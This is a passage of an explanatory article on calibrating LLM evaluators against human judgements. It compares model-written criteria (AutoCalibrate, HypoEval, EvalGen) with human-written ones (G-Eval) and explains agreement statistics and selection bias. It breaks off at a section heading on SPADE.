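# Calibrating LLM evaluators against human judgements with criteria written by models or by people

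## How a language model scores text, and what it means to calibrate it

An LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM) that scores texts, or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. Many papers call it an "LLM judge" or "autorater". Most of the texts come from language models (summaries, chatbot replies, translations), though researchers have also tried evaluators on student essays and exam answers. Researchers use LLM evaluators mainly because human rating is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures do badly on open-ended writing. ROUGE, long the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words gets a low score.

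An evaluator scores text against criteria, which are written statements of what counts as good or bad. A rubric is a set of criteria together with the rules for scoring them. Until recently, people wrote nearly all criteria, as annotation guidelines or expert checklists, and evaluators that use them often give different scores from human raters. Calibration is any adjustment meant to close that gap. One such adjustment is to have a language model write the criteria, either from a labelled set (texts that people have already rated) or from the task description alone. Whether model-written criteria bring an evaluator's scores closer to human ratings than human-written criteria do has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how one measures closeness.

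### What the evaluator receives and returns

The evaluator is usually an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides that prompt into five parts: the instructions, the criteria, the aspect to score (such as fluency), the output format and the sample. The sample may be a single text, a source together with the text made from it, or a whole conversation. The model returns a number or a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The paper also notes that many earlier prompts gave a scoring range, such as 0 to 100, but no criteria, so they didn't define what a score of 70 meant.

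An evaluator can score texts one at a time or compare them in pairs. A score measures how good a text is, so a developer can check it against a pass mark or against the score of a text that the evaluator judged separately. But scoring requires the evaluator to use the scale the way the human raters do. Pairwise comparison doesn't, because the evaluator only has to pick the better text, but the result doesn't show whether either text is good, and the better of two summaries may still be bad. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of texts, reaching 190 for 20 texts.

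People seem to find ranking easier than rating, at least for some qualities. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had crowd workers rate news summaries on a scale and also rank them. Ranking was more reliable across both datasets, while the reliability of the ratings depended heavily on the dataset and the task design. This result is about human raters and may not carry over to models.

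### G-Eval

Much of the later work starts from G-Eval, a prompting method in which people and the model each write part of the prompt. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used definitions of each quality written by people. Coherence, for instance, meant that a summary is well organised and builds from sentence to sentence, rather than being a heap of related facts. Below the definition they put the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote a short procedure: read the article and identify the main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. They then added this procedure to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score.

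The last ingredient deals with a practical nuisance. Asked for a score from 1 to 5, models return whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, and on some tasks one number (often 3) dominates. The result is a mass of ties. A language model, however, generates text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, so G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability:

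score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model puts probability 0.1 on a 2, 0.6 on a 3 and 0.3 on a 4, the score is the weighted average, 3.2. OpenAI's GPT-4, used in the main experiments, did not output token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per text and used the frequency of each score as its probability.

On SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, where 1 means that two orderings match perfectly. UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, reached 0.474, and the basic version of ROUGE 0.192. Removing parts of the method lowered G-Eval's average only slightly. It was 0.502 without the probability weights, 0.500 without the model-written steps, and 0.479 when the prompt only asked for a score from 1 to 5 on the named quality. The published averages do not match the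 columns beside them, which average about 0.54 for the full prompt and 0.47 for the bare one. With either set of figures, GPT-4 achieved most of its correlation when given only the name of the quality, and the task description, human definitions and model-written steps together added about 0.035 to 0.07.

In a follow-up study, *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that the model-written steps do not always raise the correlation with human ratings, and that requiring the model to answer with only a number, as G-Eval does, lowers it. In their tests with ChatGPT, asking the model to explain its rating consistently raised the correlation.

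G-Eval used human ratings only to test the evaluator. No rating went into the prompt or altered a score, so G-Eval is best treated as the uncalibrated baseline, which applies human-written criteria using a model-written procedure.

### Four datasets that recur

Studies in this literature repeatedly use the same few collections of human ratings, which differ in ways that affect how to interpret the results.

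For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues collected the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written about summarisation, in conference papers or a thesis.

For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had six dialogue researchers rate dialogue responses, with three rating each response. They avoided crowd workers because the instructions were long. The researchers scored 0 or 1 for whether a response was understandable and whether it used the fact it was supposed to use. They rated naturalness, interest and fit with the conversation from 1 to 3, and overall quality from 1 to 5. The ratings cover 360 responses from Topical-Chat and 300 from PersonaChat, two collections of conversations.

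QAGS is an automatic fact-checking method, but later papers mostly use the name for the human ratings published with it. To collect these ratings, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, showed crowd workers a news article and one sentence of its summary at a time. Three workers judged whether each sentence was consistent with the article, and the majority verdict was used. A summary's score is the share of its sentences judged consistent. The ratings cover 235 summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 239 much more compressed ones from the XSUM collection.

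*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with 21,362 chatbot responses, two to each prompt. The team had about 1,000 annotators in the United States, at least three per response, rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which is partway between scoring and comparing. The team found that this made the scores steadier.

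G-Eval's experiments used SummEval, QAGS and the Topical-Chat half of USR. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used SummEval, USR and HelpSteer2 to test criteria that models write for themselves.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose people score five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an evaluator scores the same summaries 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5.

| Summary | A | B | C | D | E |
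|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evaluator | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The evaluator ranks the summaries in the same order as the human judges, but its scores are one point higher on average and match theirs only for summary E. It is therefore perfect by rank correlation but poor by statistics that measure how closely the scores agree.

Rank correlation compares how two sets of scores order the texts and ignores their scale. Spearman's rho correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of texts that both sets put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Both equal 1 here, as does Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the scores. Ties complicate tau. Removing the probability weights from G-Eval raised its average tau on SummEval from 0.418 to 0.446, although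 Spearman's rho fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in tau to tied pairs being left out of the count.

Exact agreement is the share of texts on which both sides give the same score, here one in five. It has a weakness of its own, since two raters who each pass 90 per cent of all texts at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

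Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size, so for ordered scores researchers usually prefer quadratically weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

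| Statistic for the five summaries | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau, Pearson's r | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0.20 |
| Average error | 1 point |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.09 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratically weighted | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.55 |

Different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same evaluator. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment in which trained raters and an LLM graded participants' documents, the LLM's total scores on one task had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the human averages. Its weighted kappa with the individual raters on that task was −0.41 and −0.26, which is worse than chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes a less extreme case, a study with 80 per cent raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59 because one rating category dominated.

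In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested models for both correlation and agreement with human scores. They had 54 models check answers against a reference answer, on 1,994 items that three human annotators had also scored. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also had a kappa comparable to that of the annotators with one another. The other nine ordered the answers adequately, but their scores didn't match the human scores closely enough to pass.

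A reported correlation also depends on whether the data points are single texts or whole systems. Mehri and Eskenazi's automatic measure correlated with human ratings at 0.42 over single responses in Topical-Chat, and at 1.0 over systems, after they averaged each system's scores. Errors on single texts largely cancel in an average, so an evaluator can rank five chatbots well and still be quite unreliable about any one reply.

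### People as the yardstick

No evaluator can match every rater when the raters contradict each other, so papers report how well the raters agree among themselves alongside how well the evaluator agrees with them. An evaluator's kappa of 0.6 is about as good as one could ask if the raters also reach 0.6 with each other, but disappointing if they reach 0.8.

The human judgements used as the standard are themselves rather inconsistent. In SummEval, alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and, at first, only 0.41 among the experts. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the summaries on which they differed most, with access to each other's scores. The average crowd and expert scores for the same summary were almost uncorrelated, so "agreement with humans" on SummEval depends heavily on which group is used. Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert scores to compare automatic measures.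 In QAGS, alpha was 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on XSUM.

HelpSteer2 shows how filtering changes the measured agreement between annotators. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept the three annotations per response that agreed most closely, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped the responses on which the annotators still differed by more than two points. They discarded about half of the annotations in total. Some of the disagreement they removed was surely carelessness, but they acknowledge that some was honest difference of opinion, so the remaining data is an easier test for an evaluator.

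The USR ratings also contain honest disagreement. Mehri and Eskenazi estimated how much each annotator's overall score depended on the separate qualities, and found that one annotator put more weight on naturalness while another cared more about the use of knowledge. Annotators' ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.72 on Topical-Chat, but their ratings of whether a PersonaChat response was understandable had a correlation of 0.30. This was partly because some annotators did not recognise "cod" as the video game Call of Duty, which no wording of the criteria would fix.

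An evaluator's agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with one another only if both are measured the same way. Averaging three raters' scores removes some of their individual noise, so an evaluator will usually correlate better with the average than with any single rater. Comparing that correlation with the one between two individual raters makes the evaluator look better than it is. Han and colleagues avoided this by computing kappa with each annotator separately and then averaging. People had a kappa of 0.801 with one another, and the best models reached 0.81.

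Agreement among LLM evaluators is no substitute for checking them against human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small models correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human ratings, and both models scored too high. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three LLMs marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers. The average weighted kappa was 0.71 among the LLMs and 0.47 among the examiners. Nearly all of the difference came from three answers on a point the regulations don't cover. Without those three, the two panels were about equally consistent (alpha 0.79 and 0.73). Because the law doesn't settle that point, the LLMs' agreement on it does not show that their marks were accurate.

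### How widely human agreement varies

The broadest evidence comes from essay scoring, where Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025 in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. Quadratically weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies they took it from, and correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 in the 22 they took those from. Many of the studies fall below a weighted kappa of 0.70, a common benchmark in automated essay scoring.

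Agreement sometimes varied as much within a single study as between studies. In one study it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset. Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt contained a detailed rubric and sample essays. This is encouraging for calibrating through criteria, but Li and colleagues offer it as an impression they did not test. Some studies reported only their best result and others an average. The models are also old by now, with GPT-4 appearing in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. The synthesis shows there is no general answer to whether LLMs agree with human raters, so anyone who wants to use an evaluator has to check it on their own task.

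Part of the disagreement is systematic. The best-known biases of LLM evaluators are position bias (choosing an answer for its place in the prompt), length or verbosity bias (scoring longer answers higher whatever their quality) and self-preference (favouring one's own outputs over those of other models, as defined in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). Position bias has faded. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the two answers and found that LLM judges of 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict. Results on length are mixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer responses, but one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones. Liu and colleagues found signs of self-preference in G-Eval with GPT-4, which gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average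 scores than human-written ones, even when human judges had preferred the human summary. The human judges barely agreed among themselves (alpha 0.07), so this finding is suggestive at best.

### What calibration adjusts

Papers use "calibration" for several very different repairs, as the five summaries show. One use concerns confidence rather than scores. An evaluator's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 80 per cent probability are right 80 per cent of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that this property does not protect against bias.

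The most limited form of calibration corrects only the evaluator's mean score. This is often enough for a developer who wants to know the average quality of a system's output over thousands of texts. People rate a small sample, and the developer subtracts the evaluator's average error on that sample from its overall mean. In the example, the evaluator's mean is 4 and the human mean is 3, so subtracting one point corrects the mean. The individual scores become 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and still only one matches the human score. A developer who only wants to rank systems may not need even this correction, because an offset that is the same for every system leaves their order unchanged. The LLM judges in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scored 0.21 points lower than people on average, which would not affect the ranking if the offset were constant across models. The offset would not be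 constant if an evaluator favoured text from its own model family.

Score mapping goes further and adjusts every score with a function fitted to a labelled set. If an evaluator gives 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 to texts that people scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, doubling its scores and subtracting five removes the disagreement. Real data don't fit this neatly. More importantly, a function that always rises keeps the texts in the same order, so it can correct a generous or compressed scale but cannot change the rank correlation. If the evaluator has scored a fluent summary with a false claim above a clumsy but accurate one, no such mapping will reverse their order.

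Changing the criteria can, because the evaluator then scores every text again under different instructions. AutoCalibrate, a method by Liu, Yang and colleagues, takes this approach. A model writes criteria from human ratings, and the method keeps the version whose scores correlate best with those ratings. The choice of statistic matters here too. The correlation on the five summaries is already perfect, so such a search could not improve it, and the evaluator would still score a point too high.

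## AutoCalibrate: a model writes criteria from human ratings

In AutoCalibrate, people rate a set of texts, GPT-4 proposes criteria that might explain the ratings, and the criteria that best reproduce the ratings go into the evaluator's prompt. Liu and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, released the method in September 2023 and published it at a conference in May 2024. Their results are for GPT-4 as it was in 2023 and are a poor guide to current models. The design has stayed more relevant than the results, and Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) cite it in *PromptOps* as a precedent for their own procedure.

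Criteria are the obvious thing to add to a prompt that gives only a scale. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that good criteria take expertise to write and can be influenced by the writer's personal preferences. Earlier work had also found that badly written criteria can lower an evaluator's correlation with experts. Ratings are easier to obtain, since crowd workers can supply them, and merging several people's scores for a text is simpler than merging several people's guidelines.

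### How the method works

AutoCalibrate adjusts only the criteria. The model, the rest of the prompt and the scores that come out stay as they are. The aim is to find

C* = arg max f(ŝ(C), s)

Here s stands for the human ratings of the labelled set, ŝ(C) for the evaluator's scores of the same texts when its prompt contains the criteria C, and f for a correlation such as Spearman's rho. "Arg max" means the C that makes f largest. Because C is English prose, there is no formula for improving it, so the method has GPT-4 propose many versions and tests each one.

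In the drafting stage, the method gives GPT-4 a few texts from the labelled set with their human scores and prompts it to write the criteria that the raters most probably used. These criteria should explain every score shown while staying general and concise. A single sample could be unrepresentative, for instance if it contained only good summaries, so the method draws many random samples of different sizes. It generates several drafts from each, with the model's temperature (the setting that controls how much its output varies) at 1.

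The evaluator then scores the labelled set once using each draft, now at temperature 0 to keep the scores steady. AutoCalibrate keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the human ratings.

For each surviving draft, the method collects the texts whose evaluator and human scores differed greatly. GPT-4 receives the draft along with one, two or four of these texts and both scores for each. It has to work out why the scores differ and revise the criteria accordingly. It may change a part, reword the whole, add a missing rule, or make any other change that might improve them. The evaluator then scores the labelled set again under each revision, and the best of the revisions and surviving drafts becomes the final set of criteria.

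Suppose a run uses three sample sizes with five random draws each, which gives 15 drafts. Keeping three drafts and revising each five times adds 15 revisions, so the final choice is among 18 sets of criteria (the three drafts and their revisions). By then the evaluator has scored the labelled set 30 times, once for each draft and revision.

The real runs were larger. For summaries, Liu and colleagues used samples of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 rated examples. They drew four samples of each size, and the model wrote three drafts from each sample, making 60 drafts for each quality being rated. The model then wrote 24 revisions of each surviving draft. Liu and colleagues do not report how many drafts survived, but if three did, the total would have been 132 sets of criteria per quality.

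### What GPT-4 wrote

Most of the criteria ran to between 60 and 600 words. Some described what good and bad texts have in common, and others defined each score from 1 to 5. Neither form did significantly better overall, but individual drafts differed. For relevance on SummEval, a general description reached a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, while a level-by-level rubric reached 0.52, slightly below the 0.532 that GPT-4 reached with no criteria. Without the selection step, a user could easily end up with a draft that doesn't help.

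The criteria also reflected the format of the human scores. For SFRES, a dataset of sentences about restaurants that a system generated from structured data, the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 6, but GPT-4's criteria for informativeness define a 4.5 for a clear sentence that leaves out one detail. The half points presumably come from the examples, where a human score was often the average of several raters' scores.

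Some of the criteria mix qualities that human raters were meant to judge separately. The SummEval criteria for fluency require a summary to keep the article's key information and introduce nothing inaccurate, which SummEval treats as relevance and consistency. The criteria for consistency also ask for good organisation and concision. An expert might remove these requirements, but AutoCalibrate selects criteria for their correlation with the ratings, without checking whether they define the quality correctly. If raters who liked a summary's content also tended to rate its fluency higher, a definition of fluency that included content could predict the fluency ratings better than one that didn't.

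### Results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, QAGS, NewsRoom and a collection of data-to-text ratings. NewsRoom has 60 news articles with seven summaries each. The data-to-text ratings cover SFRES and SFHOT, a similar set about hotels. The table gives average Spearman correlations between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings.

| Ratings | GPT-4 without criteria | GPT-4 with AutoCalibrate's criteria | Gain |
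|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.493 | 0.529 | 0.036 |
| NewsRoom | 0.578 | 0.638 | 0.060 |
| Data-to-text | 0.344 | 0.382 | 0.038 |
| QAGS | 0.643 | 0.703 | 0.060 |

The correlations can be compared within a row but not between rows. For SummEval and NewsRoom, the correlation is computed among the summaries of one article and then averaged over articles, whereas for the other two datasets it is computed over the whole dataset. The correlation rose for all 14 combinations of dataset and quality. The smallest gain was 0.025, on the XSUM half of QAGS, and the largest was 0.095, on the CNN half.

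At least part of that largest gain probably comes from a change of scale. Under the QAGS prompt, an evaluator gives a summary 1 if it is consistent with the article and 0 otherwise, but the human score for a CNN summary is an average over its sentences and can fall anywhere in between. GPT-4's criteria for these summaries define five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so an evaluator that follows them can give partial credit to a summary with one false sentence.

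The published correlations suggest that the evaluator did use the extra levels. If two evaluators each give only two different scores to the same texts, they must have the same ratio of Spearman to Kendall correlation (with the usual correction for ties), because that ratio then depends only on the human scores. On the CNN summaries the ratio was 1.07 without the criteria and 1.12 with them, so at least one of the evaluators gave intermediate scores, and only the one with criteria had instructions that mentioned them. The gain was much smaller on XSUM, where summaries are single sentences that people scored 0 or 1, so a finer scale can't help.

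Liu and colleagues tested the revision stage's contribution by removing it and repeating the tests on every dataset except SummEval. The correlation fell in all ten cases, by 0.009 to 0.037. On average, the criteria raised the correlation by 0.051 with revision and by 0.033 without it, so drafting and selection accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

The AutoCalibrate paper also shows one revision in detail, for the fluency of NewsRoom summaries. The earlier criteria asked for suitable vocabulary and punctuation, little repetition, and the tone and style of the article. After seeing examples that the evaluator had misjudged, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right genre and format and should not, for example, be a list of bullet points. The Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The addition is sensible, and the example illustrates the process. It is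 weak evidence that the new rule helped, because the rise is small and GPT-4 changed other wording at the same time. The NewsRoom fluency criteria in the appendix do not include the new rule, so they must come from a different candidate.

The number of rated examples in the drafting prompt made no significant difference, except on the CNN half of QAGS, and 8 to 12 examples were enough on every task. Shorter criteria tended to work better for the fluency and coherence of summaries, and longer ones for informativeness in data-to-text and for factual consistency. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because fluency is easier to define. These findings draw on all the drafts, so they are less sensitive than the main results to how the final criteria were chosen.

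### A gain over no criteria

AutoCalibrate outperformed an evaluator whose prompt was identical except that it had no criteria. This comparison cleanly tests whether GPT-4's criteria are better than none, but not whether they are better than criteria written by people. Testing that would require putting a human-written set, such as the guideline that SummEval's raters used, into the same prompt. Liu and colleagues did not do this, although one of their reasons for the method is that human-written prompts may be biased.

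The closest available comparison of this kind is with G-Eval, which used human definitions of each quality. On SummEval, AutoCalibrate's average of 0.529 is above G-Eval's published 0.514. But G-Eval's four underlying scores average 0.523 as Liu and colleagues reproduce them, and about 0.54 in the original G-Eval paper. The higher figure would put G-Eval ahead. G-Eval also did better on coherence (0.582 against 0.570) and consistency (0.507 against 0.500). By these numbers, the two methods perform about equally well.

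Even a clear difference between AutoCalibrate and G-Eval would have been hard to attribute to the criteria. G-Eval words its prompt differently, adds model-written evaluation steps and averages 20 sampled scores, whereas AutoCalibrate takes one. Such details affected the Kendall correlations on SummEval. AutoCalibrate reached 0.474 and G-Eval 0.418, but GPT-4 with no criteria had already reached 0.443, so nearly half of AutoCalibrate's lead did not come from calibration. On QAGS, GPT-4 without criteria also beat G-Eval on Spearman's rho, by 0.643 to 0.611.

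Liu and colleagues tested one part of G-Eval, its model-written evaluation steps, by adding such steps to their calibrated criteria on SummEval. The average Spearman correlation was 0.523 both with and without the steps. Their explanation is that the steps only spell out what the evaluator should look for, which good criteria already do. The figure without steps should presumably match the headline 0.529, and they do not explain why it is lower. The 0.006 difference is trivial, but these averages can move for reasons unrelated to the method, and the main results have no confidence intervals.

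As with G-Eval, GPT-4 achieved most of its correlation with human ratings without criteria. On each of the four sets of ratings, its correlation without them was at least 90 per cent of the calibrated figure. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared a broader range of prompts and similarly found that highly detailed instructions helped LLM evaluators only a little. They also found that perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model, sometimes matched human judgements better than a prompted score did, especially for writing quality. These results suggest that models can apply terms such as "fluent" and "coherent" fairly well without a definition, which limits how much criteria can help, whoever writes them.

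### Choosing and testing on the same labels

A set of criteria can correlate well with a labelled set because it captures what the raters cared about, or because it happens to suit those particular texts. When someone picks the set with the highest correlation out of many, chance is likely to have inflated that correlation, and the inflation tends to grow with the number of candidates. It disappears on new texts. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the overestimate at about two standard deviations for the best of 30 equally good options, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the winner's expected score is also inflated when all the candidates are tested on the same data, even if none is truly better than the rest.

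The invented run above also had 30 candidates, 15 drafts and 15 revisions. The last choice is among 18, but the best draft always survives, so the winner is the best of all 30. Suppose that every candidate has a true correlation of 0.50 and that the labelled set holds 100 texts. Each measured correlation then has a standard error of about 0.08. Most of this error is shared by all the candidates, because the evaluator scores the same texts each time, and shared error doesn't affect which one wins. If only a tenth of the error variance is specific to each candidate, that part has a standard deviation of about 0.025, and the winner's measured correlation will be about 0.55.

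So the search would show a gain of 0.05 where there was none, which is about the size of the average gains in AutoCalibrate's results (0.036 to 0.060). The one-tenth share is a guess, and the inflation shrinks as the labelled set grows, to a little over 0.01 with 1,600 texts. How far to trust AutoCalibrate's results therefore depends on the size of the labelled set and whether it included the test texts.

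Liu and colleagues give neither piece of information in the preprint, its appendices or the conference version. They use the labelled set to supply examples for drafting, rank the drafts, find disagreements for revision and make the final choice. They never mention setting texts aside for the test. A few months later, in a paper on a related method, *HD-Eval*, much the same group stated that they had held out half of each dataset (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). This makes the omission in the AutoCalibrate paper more noticeable, but it doesn't show what they did there.

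The labelled set was probably much smaller than SummEval's 1,600 summaries, since scoring all of them under 60 drafts would take 96,000 calls to GPT-4 for each quality, before any revision. If the reported correlations come from a much larger test set that includes this sample, most of the test texts were new to the procedure and the inflation would be slight. It could be large if the correlations come from the sample itself.

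The same doubt applies to the test of the revision stage. The final pool contains the surviving drafts as well as their revisions, so adding revisions can never lower the winner's correlation on the labelled set. If the test texts were not separate from that set, ten improvements out of ten were almost guaranteed, but if they were separate, the result is good evidence for revision.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Selection alone would not normally produce gains of 0.08 or 0.09, as on NewsRoom relevance and the CNN half of QAGS, unless the labelled set was very small. It could easily produce the gains of around 0.03 on several other qualities.

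An evaluator tuned to match human ratings can agree much less with ratings that weren't used for tuning. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed an evaluator to check whether generated sentences were faithful to their source data. They rated 540 sentences themselves and repeatedly adjusted the evaluator's prompt until the scores of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, came closer to their own. The model's quadratically weighted kappa was 0.555 on those sentences, but 0.350 on 108 others that they had rated and kept out of the tuning.

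Kochelka and colleagues also ran the finished prompt on three other models that had played no part in the tuning, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. None dropped by more than about 0.02 on the held-out sentences (Kimi K3 went from 0.712 to 0.711), so those sentences were not harder in general. The researchers read DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to accidents of the tuning sample, and used Kimi K3 as their main evaluator instead. They adjusted the prompt as a whole rather than searching through sets of criteria, but the remedy for both methods is to rate some extra texts and set them aside until the end.

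*HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) built that separation into a later method of the same general kind. A model infers criteria from 30 human ratings and from summaries of research papers on evaluation, and the method keeps the five criteria whose scores correlate best with those ratings. The evaluator scores each text on the five separately and averages the results. The test sets were 640 summaries from SummEval and 210 from NewsRoom. The baseline was also tougher than AutoCalibrate's, because its prompt defined each quality.

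With Llama 3.3 70B as the evaluator, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.50 on SummEval and from 0.48 to 0.61 on NewsRoom. Criteria inferred from ratings can therefore improve agreement on texts that weren't used to choose them. As with AutoCalibrate, the improvement was larger on NewsRoom. It was uneven on SummEval, where the correlation for consistency fell from 0.56 to 0.49. Li and colleagues point out that nearly all the human scores for consistency are 5s, which leaves little variation to correlate with. HypoEval also averages five scores, which produces fewer ties than a single whole number does, so the criteria may not account for all of the improvement.

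Testing on held-out texts protects against luck in the sample, but not against changes in the texts themselves. Kleinkop and colleagues tested this with 500-turn streams of conversation between customers and online shops' chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Their procedure, Rubric Synthesis, resembles a small AutoCalibrate repeated at intervals. Each time, GPT-5.4 reads recent human ratings and writes 12 rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The best of the 12 replaces the current rubric if it does better on the same set of rated turns.

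Kleinkop and colleagues compared the result with a fixed G-Eval prompt they had generated from a description of the criteria. They measured the average distance from the human scores, which can improve by much more than a correlation does. In some streams, they placed low-scored turns first and changed the mix abruptly after turn 214. With GPT-5.4-nano as the evaluator, the medium-sized version of Rubric Synthesis had a median error 58 per cent below the fixed prompt's just before the change and 12 per cent above it just after. By the end of the stream, after further rounds of rewriting, its error was 25 per cent below the fixed prompt's.

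Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics had probably adapted to a period in which most scores were low, though they do not claim to have shown that overfitting was the cause. Other methods held up better. One that first revised the whole prompt and then added rated examples was still 20 per cent ahead of the fixed prompt right after the change. Rewriting the rubric as soon as recent errors passed a threshold, instead of on a fixed schedule, also reduced the median error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points.

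## EvalGen: a model proposes criteria and a person edits them

AutoCalibrate derives criteria from texts that people have already rated. A developer who has just written a prompt for a new application has no such ratings, and often no clear idea of what a bad output looks like. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen for this situation. A model suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and the developer's verdicts on a few outputs determine how the evaluator applies each criterion. Later work has focused on the study's observation that people changed their criteria as they graded.

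### From a prompt to a list of checks

An EvalGen evaluator is a list of pass/fail checks, and an output must pass all of them. A check can be a short Python function, such as one that counts words, or a question for a language model, such as whether a product description is entirely positive.

GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain English. Developers can choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions. They can reword or delete the suggested criteria, add others, and choose whether code or a model checks each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, because any one check may implement the criterion incorrectly or, if it is code, fail to run.

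While EvalGen runs the candidate checks on all the outputs, the developer marks outputs good or bad and can stop at any point. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that are probably bad and outputs that are probably good. It estimates quality from the results of the candidate checks, giving most weight to failures on checks that most outputs pass. When Shankar and colleagues tested this with 16 graded outputs, choosing outputs at random gave much less consistent results than alternating.

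Finally, for each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the person's grades without rejecting too many good outputs. The person can therefore influence both the criteria and the choice of candidates, but EvalGen doesn't correct the verdicts afterwards.

### Coverage and false failures

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they reject. EvalGen combines the two into a single number called alignment:

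alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the FFR. (One passage in the paper leaves out the "one minus", but the published figures fit the formula given here.) A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an evaluator that rejects everything or nothing gets 0. If four of ten outputs are bad, and the evaluator rejects three of the bad outputs and one good one, coverage is 0.75, the FFR is 0.17 and alignment is 0.79.

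Unlike kappa, alignment doesn't correct for chance. Checks that rejected half of all outputs at random would have a coverage and an FFR of about 0.5, and therefore an alignment of about 0.5.

Alignment is also a crude way to choose between versions of a single check, because the developer grades whole outputs. Suppose 40 outputs are bad, but only five are bad because they are too long. A perfect length check would have a coverage of 0.125 and an alignment of 0.22, and a faulty length check could score higher if it happened to reject outputs that were bad for other reasons. Four of the nine people who later tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

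### The comparison with SPADE

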